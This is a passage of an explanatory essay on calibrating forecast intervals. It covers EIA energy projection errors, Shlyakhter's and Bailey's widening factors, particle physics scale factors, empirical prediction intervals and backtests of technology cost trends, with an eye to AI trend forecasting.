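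They first checked the published cases, taking the highest and lowest values for each projected year from all the cases in an edition. This is the widest range a reader could get from that edition. For projections two to nine years ahead, it contained the outcome only 13.7% of the time. The range's width also varied greatly between editions, partly because EIA published more cases in some years.

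They then compared four ways to put a distribution around EIA's reference projection. All four treat each horizon separately, so the spread for a five-year projection comes only from past five-year errors or changes.

| Method | Centre | Spread | Best | Second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors as they were | Shifted by the median past error | The past errors themselves | 2 | 1 |
| Past errors, centred | The reference projection | The past errors minus their median | 4 | 4 |
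| Normal, from errors | The reference projection | Standard deviation of past errors | 9 | 5 |
| Normal, from history | The reference projection | Standard deviation of past changes in the quantity | 3 | 8 |

The last two columns count the quantities for which each method came first or second. Kaack and colleagues scored the methods with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Forecasts score better when their distributions are narrow and close to the outcome. For a single-number forecast, the score is the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

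The plain normal distribution based on past errors was best or second best for 14 of the 18 quantities, though many of the differences were small. For natural gas consumption, the two normal methods differed by 0.2%, and adding one more year of data reversed their order. The advantage over EIA's own cases was clearer. Kaack and colleagues also tried treating the distance to the furthest case as one standard deviation, which is close to Shlyakhter's reading of the ranges. The best empirical method beat that too, at 95% confidence, for every quantity except petroleum consumption. The confidence is probably somewhat overstated, because the test treats errors from successive Outlooks as independent, and they are highly correlated at long horizons.

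The method based on history is especially interesting for AI, where few forecasts are old enough to score, because it requires only a record of the quantity's past values. The spread for a five-year projection is the standard deviation of the percentage changes between all pairs of values five years apart. This measures how much growth has varied, so a quantity that grew by exactly 3% every year would have a spread of zero. The method did nearly as well as the one that used EIA's actual errors. Its weakness for AI is that most series are only a few years long, so the five-year changes would overlap almost completely.

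### Why shifting the central estimate usually failed

The first method in the table automatically lowers the next projection if past ones were mostly too high. It made the central estimate worse for 16 of the 18 quantities, all except coal production and residential energy use.

EIA's errors changed direction over time. Its coal price projections were too high for a long period and then too low. It greatly underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s, then overestimated them when growth flattened out. According to EIA, the 1994 Outlook's oil price projection was 77% above the actual price for 1998 and 59% below it for 2008. A forecaster who corrected for the latest run of errors would often have done so just as the errors were reversing.

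Kaack and colleagues also tested a no-change forecast, which repeats the last known value. It beat EIA's reference projection for 10 of the 18 quantities. They attribute this to the period studied, when growth in several series had stalled, and don't recommend the no-change forecast as a general method.

Some biases did last, however. By 2022, EIA had overestimated energy intensity (energy use per dollar of economic output) in 96% of its projections and coal-fired generation in 98%. It had overestimated wind power in only 16% and solar in 20%. Many of these projections were for the same years, so there is less evidence than the percentages suggest. Still, EIA can identify causes for some of these biases. New laws tend to reduce energy intensity, and Congress has repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar power that the reference case assumes will expire.

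It seems sensible to shift a central estimate only when the cause of past errors is known and will continue. METR's 2025 trend for time horizons turned out to be much too slow, but the energy record gives little support for assuming that current forecasts are also too slow unless one can say why the error would persist.

### The size of the errors and the shape of the tails

A normal distribution did much better here than on Shlyakhter's data because the standard deviation was calculated differently. Shlyakhter divided each error by the published range, while Kaack and colleagues used the size of actual errors. After taking logarithms of the prices, Kaack and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that the errors were normal for most quantities and horizons. With at most 31 errors per horizon, that is a weak test, but the result fits Shlyakhter's explanation of heavy tails, in which each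 error is normal but the stated spread is wrong by a varying amount. Using a realistic spread removes much of the tail.

Getting the spread right mattered more than copying the exact pattern of past errors, which worked better in only a few cases. One reason is that a distribution copied from a small set of past errors gives no probability to a miss larger than the largest of them, whereas a normal distribution does.

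The test doesn't show that extreme misses follow the normal curve. It had only 11 Outlooks at short horizons and five at nine years, too few to check how often a one-in-a-hundred miss happens. The score also depends mostly on ordinary misses. Kaack and colleagues warn that a normal distribution may underestimate extreme events. I would trust it for an 80% interval and perhaps a 95% one, but not for the chance of a miss far outside them.

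### What later Outlooks added

EIA adopted the method in its 2022 review and published standard deviations for its own errors. The two sets of figures can be compared for projections of the same length:

| Quantity | 1 year (Kaack) | 5 years (Kaack) | 10 years (Kaack) | 10 years (EIA, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Total energy consumption | 1.9% | 5.1% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
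| Natural gas production | 4.0% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| Coal consumption | 4.5% | 12.3% | 19.0% | 41.3% |
| Oil price | factor of 1.25 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 2.2 |

For most of the 18 quantities, the standard deviation of the errors was three to six times as large at ten years as at one year. Independent yearly errors would make it about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten), and errors due entirely to a wrong but constant growth rate would make it about ten times as large. The energy errors mostly fall between these two cases.

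The figures for electricity and total energy are very similar in both reviews, but for coal the standard deviation more than doubled. Part of the difference comes from dropping older editions, since Kaack and colleagues start with the 1982 Outlook and EIA with the 1994 one. The rest comes from the fall in coal use, as cheap shale gas displaced coal in power stations and later environmental rules contributed to plant closures. For a ten-year projection of coal use, the 2017 figures give an interval less than half as wide as the 2022 figures do. Empirical intervals assume that future errors will resemble past ones, which can be badly wrong when a trend breaks.

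The reference case in every Outlook from 1998 to 2018 projected that the United States would remain a net importer of petroleum through 2020, but the country became a net exporter in late 2019.

EIA's latest review, published in March 2026, compares Outlooks since 2005 with what happened. Total energy use has stayed roughly flat since the mid-2000s, while successive Outlooks projected growth. Wind and solar grew faster than projected, and coal fell faster than in most of the alternative cases. In some years gas production exceeded the case that assumed unusually plentiful supply. Nuclear generation and electricity prices stayed fairly close to the projections. EIA attributes much of the gas and oil error to drilling improvements that raised output beyond what its models assumed.

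In the 2026 Outlook, the agency also renamed its central projection from the "Reference case" to the "Counterfactual Baseline", according to Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*. The new name is more accurate, but investors and policy analysts still need an estimate of energy use in 2035, and they will probably keep using this one.

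## Formulas for widening an interval from a record of past errors

Analysts who use an official projection as a forecast usually have a published range and can look up how far earlier projections missed. The widening factor is the number they should multiply the range by so that its coverage matches the record of past errors.

Coverage alone is enough for a rough factor. Write $z_c$ for the number of standard deviations on each side of the centre that contain a share $c$ of a normal distribution: 0.67 for 50%, 1.28 for 80%, 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. If a forecaster's intervals have had coverage $c_0$ and the target is $c$, the factor is

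$$W=\frac{z_c}{z_{c_0}}$$

If a forecaster's 80% intervals have contained the truth only half the time, they reached 0.67 true standard deviations from the centre instead of 1.28. They should be widened by a factor of 1.9.

This calculation treats every stated standard deviation as too small by the same factor, which doesn't fit the heavy tails in the physics and energy records. Shlyakhter's correction lets the factor vary from case to case.

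### From an unknown standard deviation to an exponential tail

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, assumes that the central estimate is unbiased and that the true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by an unknown number $t$. Because experts are mostly overconfident, $t$ is never less than 1. The excess, $t-1$, follows the right-hand half of a normal curve with width $u$:

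$$f(t)=\frac{1}{u}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-(t-1)^2/(2u^2)}\quad\text{for } t\ge 1$$

With $u=1$, half of all stated standard deviations are too small by a factor of at least 1.7, and one in twenty by a factor of about 3 or more. With $u=3$, those factors are 3 and 7.

If we knew $t$, the normalised error $x$ would have a normal distribution with standard deviation $t$. The chance of a miss larger than $|x|$ in either direction would be $\operatorname{erfc}(|x|/(t\sqrt2))$, where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard way to write the tails of a bell curve. We don't know $t$, so we average over its possible values:

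$$S(x)=\int_1^\infty f(t)\,\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{|x|}{t\sqrt2}\right)dt$$

$S(x)$ is the chance of a miss beyond $x$ stated standard deviations, and it falls exponentially for large misses. If we ignore the shift of 1, the chance of a given $t$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-t^2/(2u^2)}$, and the chance of a large miss of size $x$ given that $t$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-x^2/(2t^2)}$. Their product is largest at $t^2=u|x|$, where it equals $e^{-|x|/u}$. The exponent is proportional to $|x|$, rather than to $x^2$ as in a normal distribution.

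A very large miss usually combines a stated standard deviation that was too small with an outcome that was unlikely even under the true one. With $u=1$, the most common way to miss by nine stated standard deviations is for the true standard deviation to be about three times the stated one and for the outcome to fall three true standard deviations from the forecast.

For practical use, with $u$ of at least 1 and $x$ of at least 3, Shlyakhter gives the approximation

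$$S(x)\approx e^{-|x|/(0.7u+0.6)}$$

The approximation is accurate near the 95% bound but less accurate far into the tails. For $u=1$ and a miss of ten standard deviations, it gives a probability of 0.05%, about twice the value of the integral.

Setting $S(x)$ to 0.05 gives the 95% bound:

$$x_{95}\approx(0.7u+0.6)\ln 20\approx 3.0\,(0.7u+0.6)$$

For $u=1$ the bound is 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution, so the widening factor is 2.0. For $u=3$ the bound is 8.1 standard deviations and the factor is 4.1. Shlyakhter and Kammen read factors of 1.9, 3.0, 4.1 and 5.2 from their graph for $u$ from 1 to 4. Widening by a factor of $1+u$ is close enough for most purposes.

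### Why one multiplier cannot correct the whole distribution

The factor of 4.1 applies only to a 95% interval. Replacing 20 with $1/(1-c)$ in the formula gives the bound for any coverage $c$, and this bound rises faster with $c$ than $z_c$ does. With $u=3$, the factor is 2.8 for a 50% interval and 5.0 for a 99% interval.

Multiplying the standard deviation by 4.1 and keeping the bell curve gives the right 95% interval but makes the 50% interval about 50% too wide. It also puts the chance of a miss beyond 20 stated standard deviations at less than one in 500,000, while the curve with $u=3$ puts it at about one in 1,100. When Shlyakhter fitted a simple widened bell curve to the physical measurements, the fit was poor enough to rule it out.

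Bailey's Student-t distribution is the main alternative to the exponential. Bailey explains that the same averaging over $t$ gives a Student-t distribution if $t^2$ follows a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, which gives $t$ a much longer tail than Shlyakhter's half-normal does. With two degrees of freedom and no further scaling, the chance that $t$ exceeds $T$ is $1-e^{-1/T^2}$. The stated standard deviation is then too large in 37% of cases and at least ten times too small in 1% of cases. Under Shlyakhter's curve with $u=1$, it is never too large and almost never ten times too small.

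With two degrees of freedom, the bound for coverage $c$ has a simple form:

$$x_c=c\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-c^2}}$$

This gives 4.3 standard deviations at 95%. The table shows the widening factors from both distributions, where $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom.

| Stated interval | Exponential, $u=1$ | Exponential, $u=3$ | Student-t, $\nu=3$ | Student-t, $\nu=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
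| 80% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

For a 95% interval based on physical measurements, the choice between $u=1$ and $\nu=2$ matters little because the two curves nearly agree there, but it matters a lot elsewhere. The chance of an error beyond ten standard deviations is 1% under the Student-t and 0.02% under the exponential. Bailey found 0.9% for nuclear data and 0.4% for particle data, much closer to the Student-t. The largest study to report exponential tails had excluded the 20% of its data that contributed most to the disagreement about each quantity.

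The Student-t also fits better than the exponential near the centre. The exponential with $u=1$ predicts that about 55% of errors exceed one standard deviation, and a Student-t with $\nu=2$ predicts 42%. Bailey found 38% for nuclear data and 41% for particle data. The exponential probably widens 50% and 80% intervals too much, because it assumes that no one overstates a standard deviation. Someone who mainly needs an 80% interval, from a source with a record like that of physics, should widen it by a factor of about 1.5 at most.

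### The factors from each record

Bailey reports the bound that contains 95% of the differences between measurements. Dividing this bound by 1.96 gives a widening factor to compare with Shlyakhter's.

| Record | 95% bound, in stated standard deviations | Widening factor at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Stable particles (Bailey) | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Medical trials (Bailey) | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| All particle data (Bailey) | 3.7 | 1.9 |
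| Physical measurements, $u=1$ (Shlyakhter) | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear data (Bailey) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Key comparisons of standards (Bailey) | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Physical constants (Bailey) | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Population projections, $u=3$ (Shlyakhter) | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Energy projections, $u=3.4$ (Shlyakhter) | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| All interlaboratory data (Bailey) | 9.0 | 4.6 |

Factors near 2 have the widest support. Shlyakhter's comes from nuclear and particle physics data, and about 200 pairs of repeat measurements of uranium in the soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio disagreed in much the same pattern. Bailey also looked at 87 pairs of results from a project that repeated published psychology experiments. The results differed by more than two standard deviations in 31% of the pairs, and by more than five in 2.3%. The curve with $u=1$ gives 25% and 1.8%.

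Bailey's factors are lower bounds for the error in a single estimate, because they miss any bias that the measurements share.

The energy and population rows follow Shlyakhter in treating the agencies' ranges as 68% intervals, but the factors of 4.1 and 4.6 apply to a 95% interval. Turning an agency's range into a 95% interval therefore requires multiplying the distance from the central projection to either end by 8.1 or 9.0.

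Shlyakhter and Kammen treated the UN's old and new ranges differently when they applied the method to its projection of France's population in 2005. The medium projection was 58.9 million, with a range of about 58.0 to 59.7 million. They treated this range as a 95% interval and widened it by a factor of 4.1, which gave 55.2 to 62.1 million. They had treated the old ranges as 68% intervals, and chose 95% for the new one to allow for the "(hopefully) improved reliability of more recent forecasts". But the UN had used the same kind of range both times, and Shlyakhter's own energy data showed no improvement between successive projections. Using 68% for both would have given an interval of about 52 to 65 million. Metropolitan France had about 61 million people in 2005, outside the UN's range but inside both of the wider ones.

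Kaack and colleagues found that EIA's widest published ranges had 13.7% coverage, which gives a rough check on the factor of 9.0 from Shlyakhter's fit. If the errors were normal and the ranges centred, the ranges would extend 0.17 standard deviations on each side, and the coverage formula would give a factor of about 11 to reach 95%. The two factors are close, though Kaack and colleagues used later editions and read the range differently.

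### When measurements disagree

Sometimes there is no record of past errors, but several people have estimated the same quantity independently, as often happens in particle physics. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the field's standard reference for the properties of particles, includes a rule for widening the error of an average when the measurements behind it disagree.

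Suppose there are $N$ measurements $x_i$ with stated standard deviations $\sigma_i$. The average $\bar x$ gives each measurement a weight of $1/\sigma_i^2$, and if the stated errors are right, the standard deviation of the average is $\left(\sum 1/\sigma_i^2\right)^{-1/2}$. The scale factor compares the actual scatter with the scatter that the stated errors imply:

$$B=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

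If $B$ is greater than 1, the group multiplies the standard deviation of the average by $B$. It leaves the average unchanged "by fiat", as *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (2020) puts it. According to *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007), the group had enlarged the error in half of the 64 tables with three or more measurements, by a factor of 2.0 on average.

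Some physicists stop trusting the average when $B$ is large. *Systematic treatment of hypernuclear data and application to the hypertriton* (2022) uses the scale factor when it is between 1 and 2, but above 2 assumes that an unknown effect is at work and that the average is unreliable. This seems right, because a large $B$ often means that one of the measurements is wrong, and widening the error bar around a compromise value doesn't identify which one.

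$B$ is also a noisy estimate when there are few measurements. If all the stated errors are right, $B$ should be about $1 \pm 1/\sqrt{2(N-1)}$, according to *A Lecture on the evaluation of atomic masses*. For one evaluation of atomic masses with 534 degrees of freedom, that is 1 ± 0.03, so the observed 1.23 was clear evidence that experimenters had been too optimistic about their errors. For four measurements it is 1 ± 0.41. Similarly, *Skeptical combination of experimental results using JAGS/rjags* (2020) notes that a $B^2$ of 2.31 is alarming with 100 degrees of freedom but unremarkable with three.

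$B$, which metrologists also call the Birge ratio after Raymond Birge, can't detect an error that all the measurements share. $B$ is only 0.2 for the four speed-of-light experiments from 1935 to 1941, so the rule would leave the standard deviation of their weighted average at 4.6 km/s, although that average was 19 km/s too low.

A more flexible method gives each measurement's error its own unknown scale factor, which is close to Shlyakhter's use of $t$. *Skeptical combination* applies this method to the mass of the charged kaon, a subatomic particle. The ordinary weighted average has a standard deviation of 0.005 MeV. Separate scale factors raise it to 0.017 MeV, because the two most precise experiments disagree and the method can't determine which one is wrong.

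### Intervals built only from past errors

If the record is long enough, a forecaster can ignore stated ranges and use the errors directly, as Kaack and colleagues did. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, give the procedure for a series of $n$ observations and a forecast $\tau$ steps ahead:

1. Choose a forecasting method and a window of $w$ observations to fit it to.
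2. Go back to each past date $i$ whose outcome $\tau$ steps later has already happened. Make the forecast $\hat y_i$ from only the $w$ observations up to that date, and record the error $e_i=y_{i+\tau}-\hat y_i$. This gives $k=n-\tau-w+1$ errors.
3. Sort the errors from lowest to highest. For coverage $c$, pick those in positions $\lfloor k(1-c)/2\rfloor+1$ and $\lfloor k(1+c)/2\rfloor+1$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
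4. Add these two errors to today's forecast to get the ends of the interval.

With 120 observations, a window of 30 and a horizon of ten steps, there are 81 errors, and the 80% interval runs from the 9th lowest error to the 73rd lowest. A forecaster who assumes the errors are normally distributed can instead use the errors' mean $\bar e$ and standard deviation $s_e$ to get the interval $\hat y+\bar e\pm z_c s_e$.

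The procedure works because it tests the forecasting method on data not used in the fit. The errors therefore include the effects of badly estimated parameters and a wrong choice of curve, which the scatter around a fitted line mostly leaves out. In one simulation, Lee and Scholtes added a constant bias to the forecasts. The 80% intervals from the usual formula contained the next value 59% of the time, and the empirical intervals contained it 79% of the time.

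This robustness requires the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A forecaster should therefore first remove any trend, for example by working with growth rates rather than levels. The window must also have a fixed length. If it keeps growing, errors shrink as data accumulate, so past errors overstate future ones.

Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead. Even 120 observations provide less evidence than they seem to, because neighbouring ten-step errors overlap. The 81 errors in the example cover only nine separate ten-step periods, which is too few to learn much about misses that happen one time in twenty.

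When the series isn't stationary, the intervals are too narrow. Lee and Scholtes simulated a random walk, which has no stable level to return to, and forecast it with a model that assumed one. At ten steps, the empirical 80% intervals contained 73% of outcomes when the errors were treated as normally distributed, and the usual formula's intervals contained 67%. A trend break would violate the assumption of stationarity more seriously.

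The intervals are also unconditional, meaning they reflect average past conditions even if the present is unusually calm or turbulent. Adding the mean error $\bar e$ is also risky, since this kind of shift usually made the energy projections worse.

### Problems with the factors

Shlyakhter's factors are too small for the projections they came from, because the fits left out the worst misses. The widened 95% interval for population reaches only 8.1 standard deviations, but the errors for 31 of the 164 countries exceeded ten. The interval would therefore have contained the outcome for at most 81% of the countries. In the later journal article, only 114 countries are within ten standard deviations, so the interval would have contained at most 70% of the outcomes.

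The energy data are worse. About a quarter of the sectors have errors beyond 100 standard deviations, so a factor that covered 95% of sectors would have to exceed 50, which would be useless for the others. It is more sensible to conclude that some published ranges carry almost no information and to look for them individually, for instance by checking for ranges that are implausibly narrow compared with the quantity's past changes.

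Leaving out outliers mattered much less in physics. If 0.9% of measurements miss by more than ten standard deviations, as in Bailey's nuclear data, including them raises the factor only from 2.0 to about 2.1.

A default factor also ignores the quality of the particular study. Shlyakhter concedes this, and adds that asking experts to judge every study is rarely feasible. Bailey's data show how much quality can matter, even within the same institutions. For measurements of physical standards by six leading national laboratories, the fitted curve implies a 95% factor of about 1.0, so the error bars needed no widening. For chemical analyses by the same laboratories, it implies about 2.9. A default of 2 would make the first set of intervals twice as wide as necessary and leave the second too narrow.

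The long tails can also reach impossible values. Shlyakhter applied the curve with $u=1$ to estimates of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The calculation used the formula $\Delta T=1.2/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the combined strength of feedbacks such as water vapour, and treated the range of $f$ from existing climate models as a 99% interval. The formula gives infinite warming at $f=1$, which is about 5.5 standard deviations above the centre. The bell curve gives $f$ a negligible chance of reaching 1, but the widened curve gives it about 0.6%. Shlyakhter recognised that negative feedbacks would eventually limit the warming, so the formula must fail before $f$ reaches 1.

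If there is a firm limit, one can cut the curve off there and rescale the rest. For a limit at $x_{\max}$ standard deviations on both sides, the chance of a miss beyond $x$ becomes

$$S_{\text{cut}}(x)=\frac{S(x)-S(x_{\max})}{1-S(x_{\max})}$$

With $u=3$ and a limit at ten standard deviations, the 95% bound falls from 8.1 to about 7.0, and the widening factor falls from 4.1 to 3.6. Most limits are less firm. Forecasters may have good reason to think an outcome is absurd without knowing exactly where to set the limit, and Shlyakhter leaves open how to cut off the tail in such cases. The choice of cutoff has little effect on an 80% interval, but it can almost entirely determine the estimated chance of an extreme outcome.

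To address the concern about default factors, Shlyakhter recommends first calculating the uncertainty by a standard method, then stating the factor separately and applying it last, so that anyone with better information can remove it. Shlyakhter would also prefer that experts include such factors themselves rather than leave this to the people who use their results.

Keeping the factor separate also prevents people from widening the same interval twice. In the kaon data, one group of experimenters had already multiplied its error by 1.52 because its results disagreed. This reduced the weight of its measurement in the average, and *Skeptical combination* found that removing the factor shifted both the average and its error. Anyone can undo the widening because the group reported the 1.52. If a forecaster publishes only the widened range, a reader who knows the record of past errors may well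 widen it again by a factor of 2 or 4.

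## Backtests of long-run technology trends

An AI trend extrapolation is usually much simpler than an EIA projection. The forecaster fits a growth rate and carries it forward from the latest data, without modeling the economy. Researchers have backtested (or "hindcast") this method on the past costs of transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and many other products. They follow Lee and Scholtes's procedure, fitting an exponential at each past date to only the data available then, and score the forecasts against later costs.

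Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations, but a technology's cost record often has only 15 or 20. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, addressed this by pooling the forecast errors of 53 technologies. To pool them, they had to work out how the expected size of an error depends on the technology's volatility and how far ahead the forecast looks.

### Progress as a random walk

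A straight line fitted to the logarithm of cost treats each year's deviation as temporary. If costs are unusually low this year, the line implies that they will be back on trend next year. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that deviations last. In their model, the logarithm of the cost, $y_t$, is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. A lucky year lowers the whole future path, because the next year's change starts from the new level.

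The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead starts from the latest value and adds $\tau$ times the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, written $\hat\mu$. The error is then

$$\mathcal{E}=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau}n_i$$

An average of $m$ independent changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and multiplying it by $\tau$ multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. Each of the $\tau$ future shocks adds another $K^2$. The total is

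$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E})=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and more past data doesn't reduce it. The second comes from uncertainty about the growth rate and makes up a share $\tau/(\tau+m)$ of the variance. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon in years equals the number of yearly changes in the data.

The forecaster must also estimate $K$ from the same few changes, and the estimate will sometimes be much too small. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond use a Student-t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. With $m=5$, the 95% interval extends 2.78 estimated standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, and the expected squared error, divided by the estimated $K^2$, is $(m-1)/(m-3)=2$ times the value in the formula.

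### An example with six data points

Suppose a measure of performance was 10, 23, 35, 98, 184 and 320 in six successive years. The five yearly changes are about 1.2, 0.6, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8 doublings. They average one doubling a year, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the forecast is 640 for next year, doubling every year after that.

The table gives each 95% interval as a factor by which to multiply and divide the forecast. For comparison, it includes the ordinary prediction interval around a straight line fitted to the same six points.

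| Years ahead | Forecast | Share of variance from the growth rate | 95% factor, random walk | 95% factor, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 17% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2,560 | 38% | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 20,480 | 55% | 12 | 2.5 |

Six years ahead, the random-walk interval runs from about 1,700 to 240,000. If the forecaster knew the true growth rate, the interval would be a third narrower on the logarithmic scale. One year ahead, it would be only 9% narrower, because next year's shock accounts for most of the uncertainty.

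The fitted line gives much tighter intervals from the same data because the six points lie close to it, and the usual formula assumes that future points will lie equally close. Six points are far too few to show whether shocks last, which is why the pooled backtest is useful.

### How well the formula matched the errors

Farmer and Lafond collected the cost histories of 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount. For the other 53, they made every possible forecast from six consecutive years of data. Six years is very little, but a short window leaves more years to test. A 15-year record, for example, yields 45 forecasts. This produced 8,212 forecasts in total, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

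They divided each error by the $K$ estimated at the time of the forecast, then averaged the squares for each horizon. The averages grew with the horizon much as $\tau+\tau^2/m$ predicts, but were about twice as large as the simple formula implied.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to shocks that come in runs, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. Yearly averages can produce such runs even when the underlying cost follows a pure random walk. They let a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, and $\theta=0.63$ matched the errors across all 20 horizons. For long windows and horizons, this multiplies the variance by roughly

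$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}\approx 1.9$$

Doubling the variance makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide. In the invented example, it raises the 95% factors from 2.1, 4.4 and 12 to about 2.9, 8.2 and 33.

The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent, since many share data and target years. Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same number of technologies and the same lengths of record to see how much the results could vary by chance. They found that the distribution of the real errors was consistent with $\theta=0.63$, and they strongly rejected a model without carry-over. They also found little evidence of heavy tails beyond those of the Student-t distribution.

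They chose 0.63 to fit those same errors, so this is less of a success than it sounds. The independent evidence is that one value worked at every horizon. When they estimated $\theta$ from each technology's own record, the average was only about 0.25, a value they rejected based on simulations. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something else, possibly trend breaks, which occur in the data but not in the model. For someone who only needs an interval of the right width, the cause of the extra error matters less than its total size.

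Someone who applied the simple formula to six data points, with a bell curve and no allowance for the uncertain $K$, would need to widen a 95% interval by a factor of about $1.4\times1.4=2.0$. This happens to equal Shlyakhter's factor for physical measurements. The factor for a fitted line is larger and grows with the horizon, so a single multiplier can't correct the intervals for every forecast length. In the example, the factor is about 2 for one year, 3 for three years and 4 for six.

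Errors in EIA's energy forecasts give the simple formula some outside support. Kaack and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these errors was mostly three to six times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead. The formula gives a ratio of 5 for $m=5$ and 3.9 for $m=16$.

Farmer and Lafond also found that errors fell as the window grew, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window they could properly test. If growth rates had shifted often, old data would have misled the forecasts and a short window would have done better. The result supports Kwa and colleagues' preference in 2025 for their long fit over their short one, although the short one proved more accurate.

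Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. Farmer and Lafond fitted $K\approx0.02+0.76\,|\mu|$, where $\mu$ is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost and $K$ is the typical size of the yearly shocks. A technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year therefore has typical shocks of about 10%. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, had a $\mu$ of −0.84 and a $K$ of 0.83. METR's 2025 doubling time of 212 days for AI task length corresponds to a change of 1.19 a year, faster than any of the 53. This gives some reason to expect large shocks in the AI series too, although it measures task length rather than cost.

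We can now check one of their real forecasts. In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt, and prices had fallen by an average of 10% a year over 33 years, with a $K$ of 0.15. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. For 2023, the same formula gives a median of $0.30 and a 95% interval from $0.07 to $1.25. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical 2023 module cost at $260 per kilowatt, or roughly $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. That is about a third of a standard deviation below the median.

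### Forecasts that use production instead of time

The main alternative to a time trend is Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested six formulas for predicting cost on 62 technologies, and Wright's law was the most accurate.

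*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the random-walk backtest with Wright's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, even when given the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Production in most of these industries grew at a steady exponential rate, so total production added little information beyond the date. The two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

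If production growth slowed, Wright's law would predict slower progress than forecasts based on time alone. AI forecasters who tie progress to training compute rather than to time also have to consider what happens when compute growth slows.

### Energy costs scored against 2019

A backtest shows how well a formula would have done, but not whether human judgement would have done better. Between 2007 and 2016, researchers asked energy specialists for probability ranges on the future costs of various technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) scored these answers against actual 2019 costs for six technologies. It also scored the forecasts that four statistical methods, based on Wright's law or a time trend, would have made from the data available at various earlier dates.

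The statistical ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, one of the research institutes involved. The statistical medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges missed partly because they were too narrow, and their ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the statistical ones.

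For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both approaches were above the actual 2019 cost, so progress had been faster than either past trends or the experts suggested. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and market forces. If so, the misses are not independent. The longest forecast also covered only ten years, and Meng and colleagues don't conclude that formulas beat experts in general.

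Wind power shows how large such a change can be. In 2015, Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, surveyed wind experts about future costs. Actual costs in 2019 and 2020 were below even the low-cost estimates to which the experts had given a 10% probability. Over the last five years of the lab's data, onshore wind costs fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate.

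Better results are possible if experts instead judge how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that converts these judgements into a range of learning rates based on past technologies. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges and the actual costs overlapped by 83% to 100%.

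*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) backtested the random-walk version of Wright's law on four energy technologies, again using the actual later production. Most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell within the 95% intervals. Forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, but their intervals were already wide because the record was short and volatile.

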